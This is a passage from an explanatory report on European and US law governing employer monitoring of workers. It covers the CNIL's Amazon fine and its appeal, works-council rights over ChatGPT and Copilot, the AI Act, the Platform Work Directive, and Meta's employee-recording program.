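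The French regulator, CNIL, inspected two of the warehouses that November, after press reports about Amazon's practices, and later received complaints from employees. In December 2023 it fined Amazon €32 million, objecting to three indicators and to how long the company kept the data (CNIL, *Employee monitoring*, 2024). Two years later the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, disagreed about the indicators.

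| Practice | What it recorded | Regulator, 2023 | Conseil d'État, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stow Machine Gun" | An item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one during storage | Unlawful | Lawful |
| "Idle time" | A scanner inactive for ten minutes or more | Unlawful | Lawful |
| "Latency" | A scanner inactive for one to ten minutes at the start or end of a shift or break | Unlawful | Lawful |
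| Storage | All quality and productivity indicators for every worker, for 31 days | Unlawful | Unlawful |

Idle time appeared as a blue bar on supervisors' screens. Amazon said a long gap usually meant a technical fault, a worker who needed help, or an excessive unauthorised break. A worker with too much idle time, or whose weekly performance fell more than 10% from the week before, could get an "awareness letter" to discuss retraining. Wolters Kluwer reports that disciplinary sanctions sometimes followed.

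The regulator accepted that Amazon's business needs precise monitoring but objected that the indicators went beyond that need. The speed indicator tracked workers' movements to the nearest second, and the two inactivity indicators meant that a worker might have to justify any interruption, however short. Amazon already had plenty of live information for spotting problems.

The regulator also thought it unnecessary to store a month of detailed data on every worker. Supervisors need current data to decide whom to help or move, but it thought weekly totals for each employee would be enough for appraisals, training and planning.

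The fine also covered smaller failures. Amazon didn't make sure until April 2020 that temporary workers received its privacy policy, and several people shared one account with a weak password in its video surveillance system.

Amazon called the findings factually incorrect and said such systems are standard in the industry. It argued that the speed indicator is meant to catch people who store items too quickly to inspect them or lift them safely, but promised to drop it and to raise the idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30. During the proceedings it also offered to cut data storage from 31 days to seven, though it hadn't done so when the inspectors visited.

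### What the appeal changed

On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État cut the fine to €15 million. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin of national court decisions, the court held that all three indicators were necessary for Amazon's legitimate interests and did not intrude excessively on workers' privacy or their right to healthy and safe working conditions.

The regulator focused on the constant observation of each worker that the indicators made possible, while the court considered what triggers each indicator and what it is for. The speed indicator applies to one of four main scanning tasks and flags possible errors without requiring anyone to work faster. Idle time appears only after ten minutes without a scan, and the measure doesn't govern legally required breaks. Latency covers only the moments around breaks, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR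 fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*.

The court's reasoning is convincing for the speed indicator, since a warning that someone is rushing hardly pressures them to rush. It is less convincing for the idle-time indicator, which may well reveal broken scanners but which Amazon also counted against workers.

Amazon lost on storage. The regulation puts the burden of proof on the employer, and Amazon could not show why it needed to keep each indicator for 31 days for purposes as different as reassigning staff and appraising them. The court found serious negligence. It also declined to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, so the ruling settles the matter for France, but courts in other member states can still rule differently on similar indicators.

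### Prompts as scanner data

An AI assistant's usage data are the closest match to Amazon's indicators. Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit record for 180 days by default, almost six times as long as Amazon kept its scanner data. An employer could use the record's timestamps to calculate the gaps between a clerk's messages and display them as a blue bar.

It would have trouble defending that bar, even after the appeal. Storing a parcel requires a scan, so a gap in scans shows that something has interrupted the work. A clerk can run the payroll all morning without typing a prompt, so a gap in her prompts doesn't show that she stopped working, and an employer can hardly claim that it needs to measure such gaps. Accenture's weekly log-in counts are about as coarse as the weekly totals that the French regulator recommended, but they have a similar problem, because data must be relevant as well as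 limited.

The speed indicator is easier to apply to AI assistants. A payroll department might flag cases in which a clerk pasted an assistant's formula into the live overtime sheet two seconds after receiving it, too fast to have checked it. The flag would cover one risky task and exist to catch errors, the features the court approved. The employer would have a reasonable case if the flag prompted a colleague to check the sheet and the company then deleted the flag. It would be much harder to justify keeping a year's tally of each clerk's hasty pastes for appraisals.

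The storage ruling probably matters most for prompts. Shortening the retention period doesn't fully address it, because the court objected more to the missing justification than to the length of the period. A company that deletes all prompts after 30 days keeps them for only one day less than Amazon's 31. A longer period can be lawful for records that a specific duty requires. Applying one retention period to every prompt and justifying it by security, appraisal and training all at once looks a lot like what Amazon did.

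The comparison also fails because a scanner records only that a worker paused, not why. The regulator worried that Amazon's staff would have to explain their interruptions. A clerk may do so without being asked if she tells an AI assistant that her hand has gone numb and asks whether she should stop for the day. Her employer then has the length of the pause from the audit record and a medical reason for it from her prompt. Amazon had only the length of pauses, and H&M's managers had to collect medical details in conversation, but Microsoft's customers can get both through one set of tools.

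In theory, the clerk can enforce these rules herself by asking for a copy of everything her employer holds about her, including any score based on her prompts. The Wolters Kluwer analysis doubts that such rights help employees much, because using them means confronting the boss. The request could also alert her manager that she is preparing a complaint. None of the three fines began with one worker's request. A technical fault exposed H&M's files, press reports led inspectors to Amazon, and a human rights association complained about Uber on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Amazon's workers carried the scanner and could suspect that it was timing them, but a clerk gets no sign that someone has searched the hidden folder in her mailbox.

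## European rules on ChatGPT and Copilot at work: Hamburg and Trondheim

Regulators fined H&M and Amazon only after both companies had built detailed records on their staff. German workers who have elected a works council can step in earlier, because their employer needs the council's consent before introducing some kinds of technology. In 2024, a council in Hamburg tried to use that right against ChatGPT.

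### Why the Hamburg council lost

The employer, a global manufacturer of medical technology, wanted its staff to try generative AI. It published guidelines on its intranet and allowed staff to use ChatGPT for work. Use was voluntary, and those who used ChatGPT had to open private accounts, according to the law firm Loschelder (2024). They also had to pay any costs themselves, according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024). The council asked the Hamburg Labour Court for a temporary injunction to stop staff using ChatGPT and take the guidelines off the intranet.

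Section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils a right of *co-determination*, which means an employer needs its council's agreement on a list of matters. If the two can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. The list includes technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, has long interpreted "designed to" as "able to". An employer therefore needs the council's consent for a device that can record what individuals do, even if the employer promises never to look at the data.

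The council relied on that item and two others, one on workplace conduct and one on health, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council*. On 16 January 2024 the court rejected all three arguments. It held that the guidelines told staff how to do their work, which an employer can decide alone, and that the council had shown no specific danger to health.

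On monitoring, the court relied on the fact that staff used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through a browser, according to the law firm Bird & Bird. The employer had not installed ChatGPT on its systems and could not see the chats, which OpenAI held. The browser recorded which sites staff visited, but the company already had an agreement with its employee representatives about browsers.

That reasoning fits the facts of the case, but the facts would differ if an employer used Purview or a network gateway to capture prompts to personal accounts. Either tool can monitor individuals, so a German employer would need the works council's consent to install it.

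The ruling came from a court of first instance in urgent proceedings, and other courts may disagree. Law firms have still given employers general advice based on it. Buse's *ChatGPT & co. at work* concludes that internal rules on generative AI basically don't need the council's approval.

An employer that follows this advice has a reason to send its workers to private accounts, because that lets it avoid a negotiation. The payroll clerk's employer then can't read her question about the numb hand, but the rows of colleagues' pay that she pasted go to OpenAI under consumer terms. Under EU law the employer is still responsible for that data, and it has no contract that controls what OpenAI does with it.

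### When the employer buys the accounts

If the Hamburg company had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the council would probably have won on monitoring, because OpenAI would have given the employer files containing each worker's name and messages. The employer's intentions would not have mattered. Copilot's audit record would also be enough, even without the text of the messages, because it shows who used Copilot and when.

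The Federal Labour Court had already ruled in March 2022 on a company that wanted to introduce Office 365, the Microsoft software that Copilot runs in, at all its sites. The court accepted that the software could be used to monitor staff. It held that the company-wide works council had to negotiate over it, because one central administration could access the data from every site. The council at a single site therefore can't insist on better terms for Copilot if the company runs it centrally.

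A council with this right can bargain over most of the settings that determine who reads a prompt. The 12 clerks' representatives could insist that managers never use the logs in appraisals, that a council member is present whenever someone opens a named person's chats, and that the company deletes them after 30 days. They could also ask to approve the keyword lists, to keep out words like "grievance". Purview's regional limits on investigators would make it easier to apply a German agreement only in Germany.

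Councils often lack the technical knowledge to negotiate over such settings. Since 2021 the Works Constitution Act has treated an outside expert as necessary when a council has to assess AI, so the council no longer has to argue that it needs one. The employer pays for the expert.

In December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a works agreement must meet the GDPR in full and that judges can check whether it does. The case came from Germany, where an employer had sent staff data to its parent company's servers to test the personnel software Workday. The agreement covered details such as names and work telephone numbers, but the company had also sent salaries, home addresses and tax numbers. In May 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded €200 to the employee who had sued.

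That is a small sum for years of litigation, but an employer that misused a whole workforce's prompts could face the same claim from every worker. The ruling also protects workers from harmful agreements made by their own representatives. For example, if a council let managers search prompts for illnesses in exchange for a pay rise, the clerk could still challenge the search.

In France, staff committees have a right to be consulted but no veto, and this right can be enough to delay a tool. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend several AI applications because it had put them into use before finishing its consultation. The company had called this a pilot, but the court found that it was a first stage of introducing the tools because the staff concerned were already using them.

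Consultation may also benefit the employer. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. The sample is small, and companies that agree to such an experiment probably have better relations with their staff than most.

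All of this depends on having a works council, which German workers have to elect, and those in most small firms never do. The GDPR still covers a clerk at such a firm, but no worker representative has a right to see the settings before the system goes live.

### Trondheim: Copilot and the mailbox rules

The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), in Trondheim, tested Microsoft 365 Copilot with a limited group of staff before deciding whether to adopt it. It worked with Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, which runs a "sandbox" where organisations can work through the legal problems of a new technology before using it. NTNU (2024) published its own findings in June and presented them as a snapshot of one period, not as a scientific study or a recommendation for or against the product. Datatilsynet (2024) published the project's final report in November.

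Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. The project also had to consider a special Norwegian regulation on when an employer may open a worker's mailbox. This regulation is directly relevant to prompts because Copilot keeps its copy of each one in a hidden folder in that mailbox.

An employer may open a worker's mailbox when it needs to for daily operations or another legitimate interest of the business, or when it has good reason to suspect a serious breach of duty or conduct that could justify dismissal. It must tell the worker beforehand if possible and let her comment. She may attend the opening and bring a union representative or someone else. If the employer couldn't warn her, it has to inform her in writing afterwards. The rules also cover material she has deleted that survives in a backup.

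The payroll clerk would be much better off under these rules than under the settings Microsoft supplies. If a lawyer wanted to search her mailbox for messages about overtime, she would normally find out in time to object to anyone reading her question about the complaint.

The regulation also forbids employers from monitoring how staff use electronic equipment, including the internet, except to run the network or to detect or investigate security breaches. An employer that scans prompts for leaked passwords can probably rely on the security exception. Microsoft's suggested policy of sending every AI interaction to a reviewer fits neither exception.

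Scanning prompts for harassment is harder to classify under these rules. It serves a good purpose, but harassment isn't a breach of network security, so a Norwegian employer might have to wait for a complaint and then open one mailbox, which would miss unreported cases.

Copilot can also help a manager monitor staff without access to their prompts. It works with every file and email its user can open. A manager could ask it what one clerk contributed to the shared overtime sheet this month and get an assessment in seconds that used to take an afternoon of reading. The clerk would see no sign of this, because the question would be stored in the manager's mailbox.

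NTNU has since let its staff use Copilot's chat assistant, but for now only through Teams, according to *Copilot*, the university's help page for staff and students. On 19 March 2026 NTNU made the assistant unavailable to employees in Outlook, in the mobile app and on the web. Microsoft was expanding what the assistant could do in Outlook, and NTNU wanted time for new privacy and security assessments.

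A data protection assessment of Copilot goes out of date whenever the vendor adds a feature. The Danish agency Økonomistyrelsen published the first version of its assessment on 1 December 2025 and the second less than three months later. Its *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026) is 245 pages long, and few employers could repeat that work every quarter.

In its checklist, Vestland fylkeskommune (2025), a county government in western Norway, suggests that each unit state what it will use Copilot for and which problem that addresses. The unit should also list its measures against the risks, and consider contacting Datatilsynet before starting if the risk to privacy is high. If a payroll department had given its purpose as "checking overtime formulas", it would find it difficult to defend later searching employees' prompts to appraise them.

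SURF, the Dutch education sector's IT organisation, was concerned about what Copilot generates about people. It had advised schools and universities against using the product, then lowered its risk rating to medium after Microsoft made privacy improvements. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* reports that SURF still recommends caution and wants a copy of every complaint about inaccurate personal data. If a manager asks Copilot to summarise an employee's year and it invents a missed deadline, the mistake may reach the appraisal before the employee sees it.

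### What the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, has two rules that matter for prompts. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban probably doesn't cover software that reads a worker's chats for signs of stress, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inference from *biometric data*, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour. The European Commission's guidelines therefore apply the ban to software that infers emotions from a person's face, voice or way of typing, but not from written text.

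If the clerk types that she can't face another month like this, a program may flag her as unhappy without breaking this rule, but the employer breaks it if she dictates the sentence and the program analyses the tremor in her voice. Burger King's plan to account for tone of voice in its headsets could break the ban in Europe if the software inferred how staff felt. The exceptions are narrow, and the guidelines don't accept detecting burnout at work as a medical use.

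The second rule concerns *high-risk* systems, which the Act allows under strict conditions. They include AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, and AI intended for decisions about promotion or dismissal. A classifier that scored each clerk's prompts for her appraisal would be high-risk. Microsoft's insider risk score may be too, since it rates how individual workers behave. The Act's exemptions for minor tasks don't apply to systems that profile people.

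An ordinary assistant is not high-risk under the Act, because its maker intends it for general office work. An employer can make it high-risk by changing its purpose, for example by giving a general chatbot a year of prompts and asking it to rank the staff. The employer then takes on the maker's duties under the Act, such as testing for accuracy. It must also assign trained people to oversee the system, and tell workers and their representatives before using it.

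These duties would have applied from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then an employer can run such a ranking without meeting any of them, though the GDPR still applies.

The Act also covers only AI. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* that most of the tools in the OECD's survey of managers are not AI. Accenture's count of weekly log-ins is simple addition, as was Meta's token leaderboard. An employer in the EU could refuse someone a promotion because of either number, and the Act would not apply.

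The same survey suggests that European law has some effect anyway. Stan reports that 67% of US firms use software to sanction workers, compared with 4% of European firms. The gap in monitoring is much smaller, so European managers seem to watch their staff nearly as much but leave sanctions to people. They may also be more reluctant to admit to automated sanctions, because their lawyers have probably warned them about the practice.

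### What platforms may not do

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further, but only for companies that organise work through an app or website, such as delivery and ride-hailing firms. It protects self-employed couriers as well as employees. Article 7 bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data "in relation to private conversations", including conversations with other platform workers and their representatives. Platforms also may not use these systems to predict whether someone will exercise fundamental rights, such as the right to join a union or take collective action. Nor may they use them to infer a worker's health, emotional state, religion or union membership, or to collect data while the person isn't working.

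The table compares what the two laws would mean for software that analyses prompts.

| What the software does | AI Act, any employer | Platform Work Directive, platforms only |
|---|---|---|
| Infers mood from the wording of prompts | Not banned; high-risk duties from December 2027 if it evaluates staff | Banned |
| Infers mood from voice or typing rhythm | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Banned |
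| Scores prompts for appraisals | High-risk duties from December 2027 | Allowed, if the platform discloses it and people oversee it |
| Predicts who will join a union | High-risk duties from December 2027 if it monitors or evaluates staff | Banned |
| Processes private conversations | No specific ban | Banned |

It is unclear whether a chat with an AI assistant is a "private conversation". The directive's examples are exchanges between people, so a platform could argue that a courier who types into the company's own assistant is talking to the company. The courier could reply that the list of examples isn't complete, and that a question about numbness in his hand is private no matter who answers it. Either way, the ban on inferring health would protect him.

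The ban on predictions fits prompts better. A platform that used profiling software to find out which couriers were about to organise a strike would clearly break the rule. Predicting a complaint about one manager is less clearly banned, because the directive's examples are collective rights.

These bans apply to automated systems, so they don't cover a supervisor who opens a single chat and reads it. That case is left to the GDPR or national law.

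EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. That day, the Commission urged them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Many were late. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress across the EU in August as slow and expected the main Czech provisions to apply from January 2027. Germany had not published a draft by 28 September, three days after its upper house, the Bundesrat, asked the government for a bill, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

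The delay affects workers because a directive binds governments, so a courier in a country without a national law generally can't rely on the directive in court against a private company. A government could also use its law to extend the bans to every employer, but Eurofound reports that Germany doesn't plan to extend them beyond platforms.

### Proposals to cover all workers

The payroll clerk doesn't work for a platform, so none of these bans protects her. The labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano argue that she needs more than privacy law, because an employer can comply with the GDPR and still impose unreasonable targets. They cite an October 2026 survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized EU companies used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses.

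On 17 December 2025, the European Parliament voted by 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, to ask for rules on algorithmic management at work (*Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, 2025). Its recommendations include several of the platform bans, among them the one on private communications. But Parliament can't introduce EU laws itself and can only ask the Commission to do so. Shortly before the vote, the centre-right European People's Party had the word "legislative" removed, so Parliament asked only for a "proposal", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament called on European Commission for a ‘proposal’*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, thought this ambiguity was unlikely to end the Commission's internal deadlock over whether to include such rules in its planned Quality Jobs Act.

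The Commission replied on 10 March 2026. It repeated a general commitment to answer such requests with a legislative act, but made this depend on consultations with unions and employers. It also wanted to enforce existing protections first, add "targeted complementary measures" only where necessary, and avoid duplicating the AI Act and the GDPR. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026) reports that a source in Parliament called the reply "real doublespeak".

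A new law on prompts would partly duplicate the GDPR, which already makes it hard to use a security archive for appraisals and protects the clerk's question about her hand. But under the GDPR, an employer that wants to predict complaints can claim a legitimate interest, and someone must then weigh that interest against the clerk's. A flat ban would remove the need for that weighing. A new law could also cover simple calculations such as log-in counts, which the AI Act leaves out.

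In July the Commission opened a second round of consultation on the Quality Jobs Act. One of its five subjects was algorithmic management, including how to protect employees from "excessive monitoring" (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). According to the union federation industriAll Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation welcomed the choice of subjects but asked for binding law, objecting that the Commission still listed non-legislative measures as options. By contrast, Bitkom, which represents Germany's digital industry, had urged Parliament the previous autumn to reject its own report.

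Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to ban intrusive surveillance and the monitoring of union activity. They would also give workers an independent human review, and make employers suspend harmful systems and take responsibility for software they buy from vendors. Oxford's *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), a policy blueprint, makes similar proposals and adds a right to accurate employment decisions. With that right, a worker whose prompts are scored could challenge a wrong inference about her skill without first having to prove that the employer was not allowed to make it.

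According to *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026), the Commission had still not decided in August whether to propose one directive or several laws. The responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped to have the proposal adopted in early December. On 1 December it was still unpublished, and 800 workers from construction, food, hospitality and transport rallied outside the Commission's headquarters in Brussels. The three union federations behind the rally said they would judge the act by its rules on subcontracting and labour agencies, according to EFBWW, the builders' and woodworkers' federation. Their demands did not include monitoring, so the Commission could weaken the monitoring chapter and still satisfy them.

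Publication would only start the process. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and countries had until December 2026 to apply it. If a directive for all workers took as long, it would apply to the payroll clerk from the end of 2031.

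## United States: Meta's recording of its employees, and proposed laws

Workers in the United States have no federal equivalent of the GDPR. What an employer may record depends mostly on statutes from 1935 and 1986, and on the law of the state where someone works. In April 2026 Meta, which was already counting the tokens its engineers used, began recording what US staff typed and clicked on their work computers, to train AI. It stopped two months later, without an order from a court or regulator, after a security failure made the recordings accessible to the whole company.

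### What Meta recorded

Meta announced the program, the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), in a staff memo on 21 April. The software logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and took occasional screenshots on a list of work apps and websites, according to *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026). Meta wanted to build agents that could do office tasks, but its models still handled things like dropdown menus poorly. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told staff that models "learn from watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were smarter on average than the contractors it could hire for the job.

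The approved list included Gmail, Google Chat and Metamate, Meta's internal AI assistant, according to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*. Meta therefore set out to record employees' use of an AI assistant, among other activity. A keystroke log can also include text that was never sent, which a chat log would not. If a worker types that she is thinking of complaining about her manager, then deletes the sentence before sending it, the assistant never receives it, but the keystroke log may still contain it.

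Meta promised to use the data "solely" to train AI models and to keep it out of performance reviews. It also said it had safeguards for sensitive content. At a staff meeting on 30 April, Zuckerberg said that "no human is looking at or watching" what people did on their computers, according to Common Dreams, a news site.

Meta staff saw a pop-up asking them to enable the recording tool. When one asked how to opt out, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied that nobody could opt out on a work laptop. He suggested that employees worried about the health and financial details in their Gmail not check personal email at work, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Meta did not install the tool in Europe, which Platformer attributes to European privacy law and worker protections.

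### The protests

On 12 May, employees put up flyers in at least five US offices calling Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and asking colleagues to sign a petition against MCI. A worker in London changed their name on internal platforms to "Union Rep" and began recruiting for a British union, according to *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026).

At the end of May, Paul and Sterling of Reuters reported that MCI collected more than Meta had first described. It drew on more than 200 apps and websites, and some staff complained that it had used up their monthly home internet allowance within days. It also captured emails and direct messages that people outside the US sent to US colleagues. Meta replied that it was focused on how people interact with computers, not the content on their screens.

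One employee used Anthropic's Claude to analyse MCI's log files. She concluded that Meta had attached MCI to its existing data security software, which gave the tool staff's code changes, the web addresses they visited and whatever they copied and pasted. In a post that later disappeared, she wrote that the combined data could support "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". Meta called the post's conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to say whether it had removed the post. Other employees had replicated the analysis, which makes the denial harder to accept without details.

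In early June Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes and let some request exemptions. Pausing works for a planned task, such as booking a doctor's appointment, but less well for prompts, because a worker may ask an assistant about a formula and mention her health three messages later. Pausing also doesn't stop a colleague's laptop from recording what she writes to that colleague in a chat.

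### The exposed prompts

Meta discovered on 18 June that employees had access to MCI data they should not have been able to see. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president, said the company had dealt with the problem within four hours, but the first fix failed, according to *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (Ticong, 2026).

An internal notice on 22 June said that data in 45,000 database tables had been open to anyone in the company. The tables included "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people and performance data", according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. The notice did not say which programs the prompts came from, but Metamate was on the approved list. The technology site Futurism describes the prompts as employees' full AI prompts.

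Meta paused the program the same day and said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Bosworth conceded that Meta's implementation of MCI fell short of its own privacy review. Meta's promises in April had concerned what it would do with the data, so leaving the files open to 70,000 employees would not necessarily break them.

The petition gathered more than 1,800 signatures. In mid-September the program was still suspended but not cancelled, and Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if the program resumed, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings.

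### Did the recordings reach the layoffs?

The 26 employees suing Meta over its May layoffs allege that it used data of this kind to help choose them for dismissal. Their complaint describes a monitoring program that Meta "later announced internally" as MCI, according to Human Resources Director's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*. The complaint also lists Metamate among the systems that scored and ranked staff. If that is right, Meta broke its promise about performance reviews.

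Meta denies it. Linh Doan, a personnel director, told the court that the criteria included job level, tenure and past performance ratings. Monitoring data could still have affected the decision if managers had used it to set those ratings.

In July the judge, William Orrick, refused to halt the layoffs while the claims went to arbitration. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports that he found "serious questions going to the merits" but not that the workers would probably win. He reasoned that an arbitrator could later compensate them for lost pay, health cover and shares. He was less sure about four workers on visas that Meta sponsored, who would have 60 days to find a new sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. Because Meta's contracts send such disputes to private arbitration, the public may never learn whether anyone used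 the recordings.

### Intercepting a prompt

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 is the federal law that comes closest to covering MCI. Its first part, which updated an older wiretapping law, forbids intercepting electronic communications and lets victims sue. Most courts take "intercept" to mean capturing a message's contents while it is in transit.

That definition excludes most monitoring of workplace accounts. When an employer reads a prompt in Copilot's hidden mailbox folder or OpenAI's log files, the message has already arrived, so reading it is not interception. A browser extension or network gateway that copies a prompt on its way to the worker's personal ChatGPT account looks much more like interception, and the employer then needs an exception.

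Consent is the usual defense for intercepting communications. One party's consent is enough under federal law, unless the purpose of the interception is itself a crime or a civil wrong, and courts often infer consent from clear notice and continued use. Meta's pop-up and Bosworth's blunt answer would therefore probably help the company, because staff who kept working knew what it was recording. Such consent would probably be invalid under the GDPR.

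One party's consent also covers the other side of the conversation, so an employee in Texas who accepts monitoring exposes the messages a colleague in London sends her. California's wiretapping law generally requires everyone's consent. Someone outside Meta who emailed a Meta employee in California without being told about MCI might have a better claim than the employee.

The *business use* exception dates from the era of telephone extensions. It excludes telephone equipment that a company uses in the ordinary course of its business, such as the line a supervisor uses to listen to sales calls. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a federal appeals court held that an employer could listen to a personal call only long enough to establish that it was personal.

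Applied to prompts, that rule would let the payroll clerk's employer read her question about the lookup formula but require it to stop reading at the one about her numb hand. Software that copies every prompt couldn't follow that rule. The exception's wording also refers to telephone equipment, so an employer probably couldn't use it for chat logs. A company with a signed monitoring policy has no reason to rely on the exception, because consent isn't limited to work-related prompts.

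Keystrokes may fall outside the law for a different reason. In *United States v. Ropp* (2004), a federal judge in California dismissed a charge against a man who had attached a recording device to the cable between a keyboard and a computer. The judge reasoned that the signals were travelling inside one machine and not over a system that affects interstate commerce. Other courts have been less willing to exempt software that copies messages as people send them. An employer that logged keystrokes without telling anyone would be relying on an unsettled point of law.

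### Reading a stored prompt

The second part of the 1986 law, the Stored Communications Act, forbids breaking into a service to read messages stored there, but exempts access authorised by the service's provider. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), an appeals court applied that exemption to an insurance company that had searched an agent's email on the company's own system.

Meta builds and runs Metamate, so it qualifies as the provider. The provider of ChatGPT Enterprise is OpenAI, which authorises its customers to export their staff's messages. The clerk's employer therefore does not break this law by reading a workplace account, whether to trace a leak or to satisfy a manager's curiosity.

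The law protects her personal account. If she once signed in to ChatGPT on an office computer and the browser saved her password, a manager who used it to read her history would probably break the law. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp* (2008), a New York federal court found that a gym owner broke the law by using login details saved on a company computer to read a former employee's private email. The company's policy said staff had no privacy on its systems, but the messages were on Microsoft's Hotmail servers.

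Both parts of the 1986 law regulate how an employer obtains a message, but neither limits how the employer then uses it. If the clerk's employer lawfully reads her prompts and uses them in her appraisal, the law, unlike the GDPR, gives her no grounds to object.

### Labour law

An employer's purpose does matter under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. The law protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union, but excludes supervisors. Employers may not spy on such activity or make staff think they are spying on it.

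The clerk's question about her own complaint is probably outside this protection, because she is acting alone. She would have a much stronger case if she asked Copilot to draft a message inviting her 11 colleagues to challenge how the company calculates overtime. An employer that searched prompts for "union" or "petition" to find organisers would be breaking the law, whichever account the organisers had used. An employer that came across her draft while tracing a leak might not be breaking the law, but it could not lawfully punish her for the draft.

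The Meta employees' flyers and petition are standard examples of protected activity, at least for those who aren't supervisors. It is less clear whether recording everyone's screens is unlawful because it discourages people from organising. Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, proposed in an October 2022 memo that it could be. She wanted the board to presume a violation if an employer's monitoring, taken as a whole, would tend to deter a reasonable employee from protected activity, unless the employer showed a legitimate need that it could not meet less intrusively. Even an employer whose need outweighed workers' rights would normally have had to tell them what technology it used, why, and what it did with the results.

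The board never adopted the test, and Abruzzo's successor, William Cowen, withdrew the memo in February 2025. Spying on organisers remained illegal, but the withdrawal mattered for cases like MCI because workers can't sue under the act themselves. They have to persuade the general counsel's office to bring a case, and that office no longer has a policy of pursuing monitoring in itself.

### New York and California

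Since May 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor phone, email or internet use to tell new staff in writing. Staff must acknowledge the notice, and the employer must post it where people can see it. The attorney general can impose a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one. Connecticut and Delaware have similar rules.

The notice can be a single general sentence saying that the company may monitor any electronic communication at any time. It doesn't have to mention AI assistants, and it also helps the employer show consent under federal law. An employee who signed it on her first day might not realize that it covers a chatbot introduced three years later.

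California's consumer privacy act goes further, and has fully covered the employees of larger businesses since January 2023. These employers must tell staff what data they collect and why, and may use it only as reasonably necessary and proportionate for those purposes or compatible ones. This is close to the European rule of purpose limitation. Staff can also ask to see, correct or delete their data, with exceptions.

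Meta told employees that it could not look up or delete one person's MCI data because it had "dissociated" the data from identifying information. California's privacy act exempts data that a company can't reasonably link to a person. But prompts and private conversations often identify their authors, so the exemption would be open to challenge. The clerk couldn't sue over this herself, because the act lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches and leaves enforcement of its other rules to the state.

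Two newer sets of California rules cover automated decisions, and they define them differently.

The state's privacy regulations, approved in September 2025, apply when software replaces or "substantially" replaces human judgment in decisions such as promotion or dismissal. They gave employers until January 2027 to start warning staff before using such software, explaining its logic on request and, with exceptions, letting people opt out. They also require a written risk assessment before an employer uses software to infer someone's ability or performance by systematically observing them at work. An employer would probably need one to score the clerk's prompts, even if a manager made every final decision.

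California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, forbid discrimination through automated systems, including those that only assist a human decision. So Meta's defence that people chose whom to lay off would not be enough by itself in California if those people had used a biased ranking. The plaintiffs cite these regulations and also rely on *disparate impact*, the rule that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group and the job doesn't require it. The Trump administration has told federal agencies to stop prioritising such cases, but Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*, note that workers can still bring them.

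### Bills on surveillance and automated discipline

Lawmakers have tried to close the gaps with bills that limit what employers may collect or infer, whatever the staff handbook says.

| Bill | What it would have done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Spying Bosses Act, US Senate, 2023 | Made employers disclose monitoring; barred them from using it to track union activity or off-duty conduct | Lapsed in January 2025 |
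| SB 7, California, 2025 | Barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss; required notice | Passed; vetoed in October 2025 |
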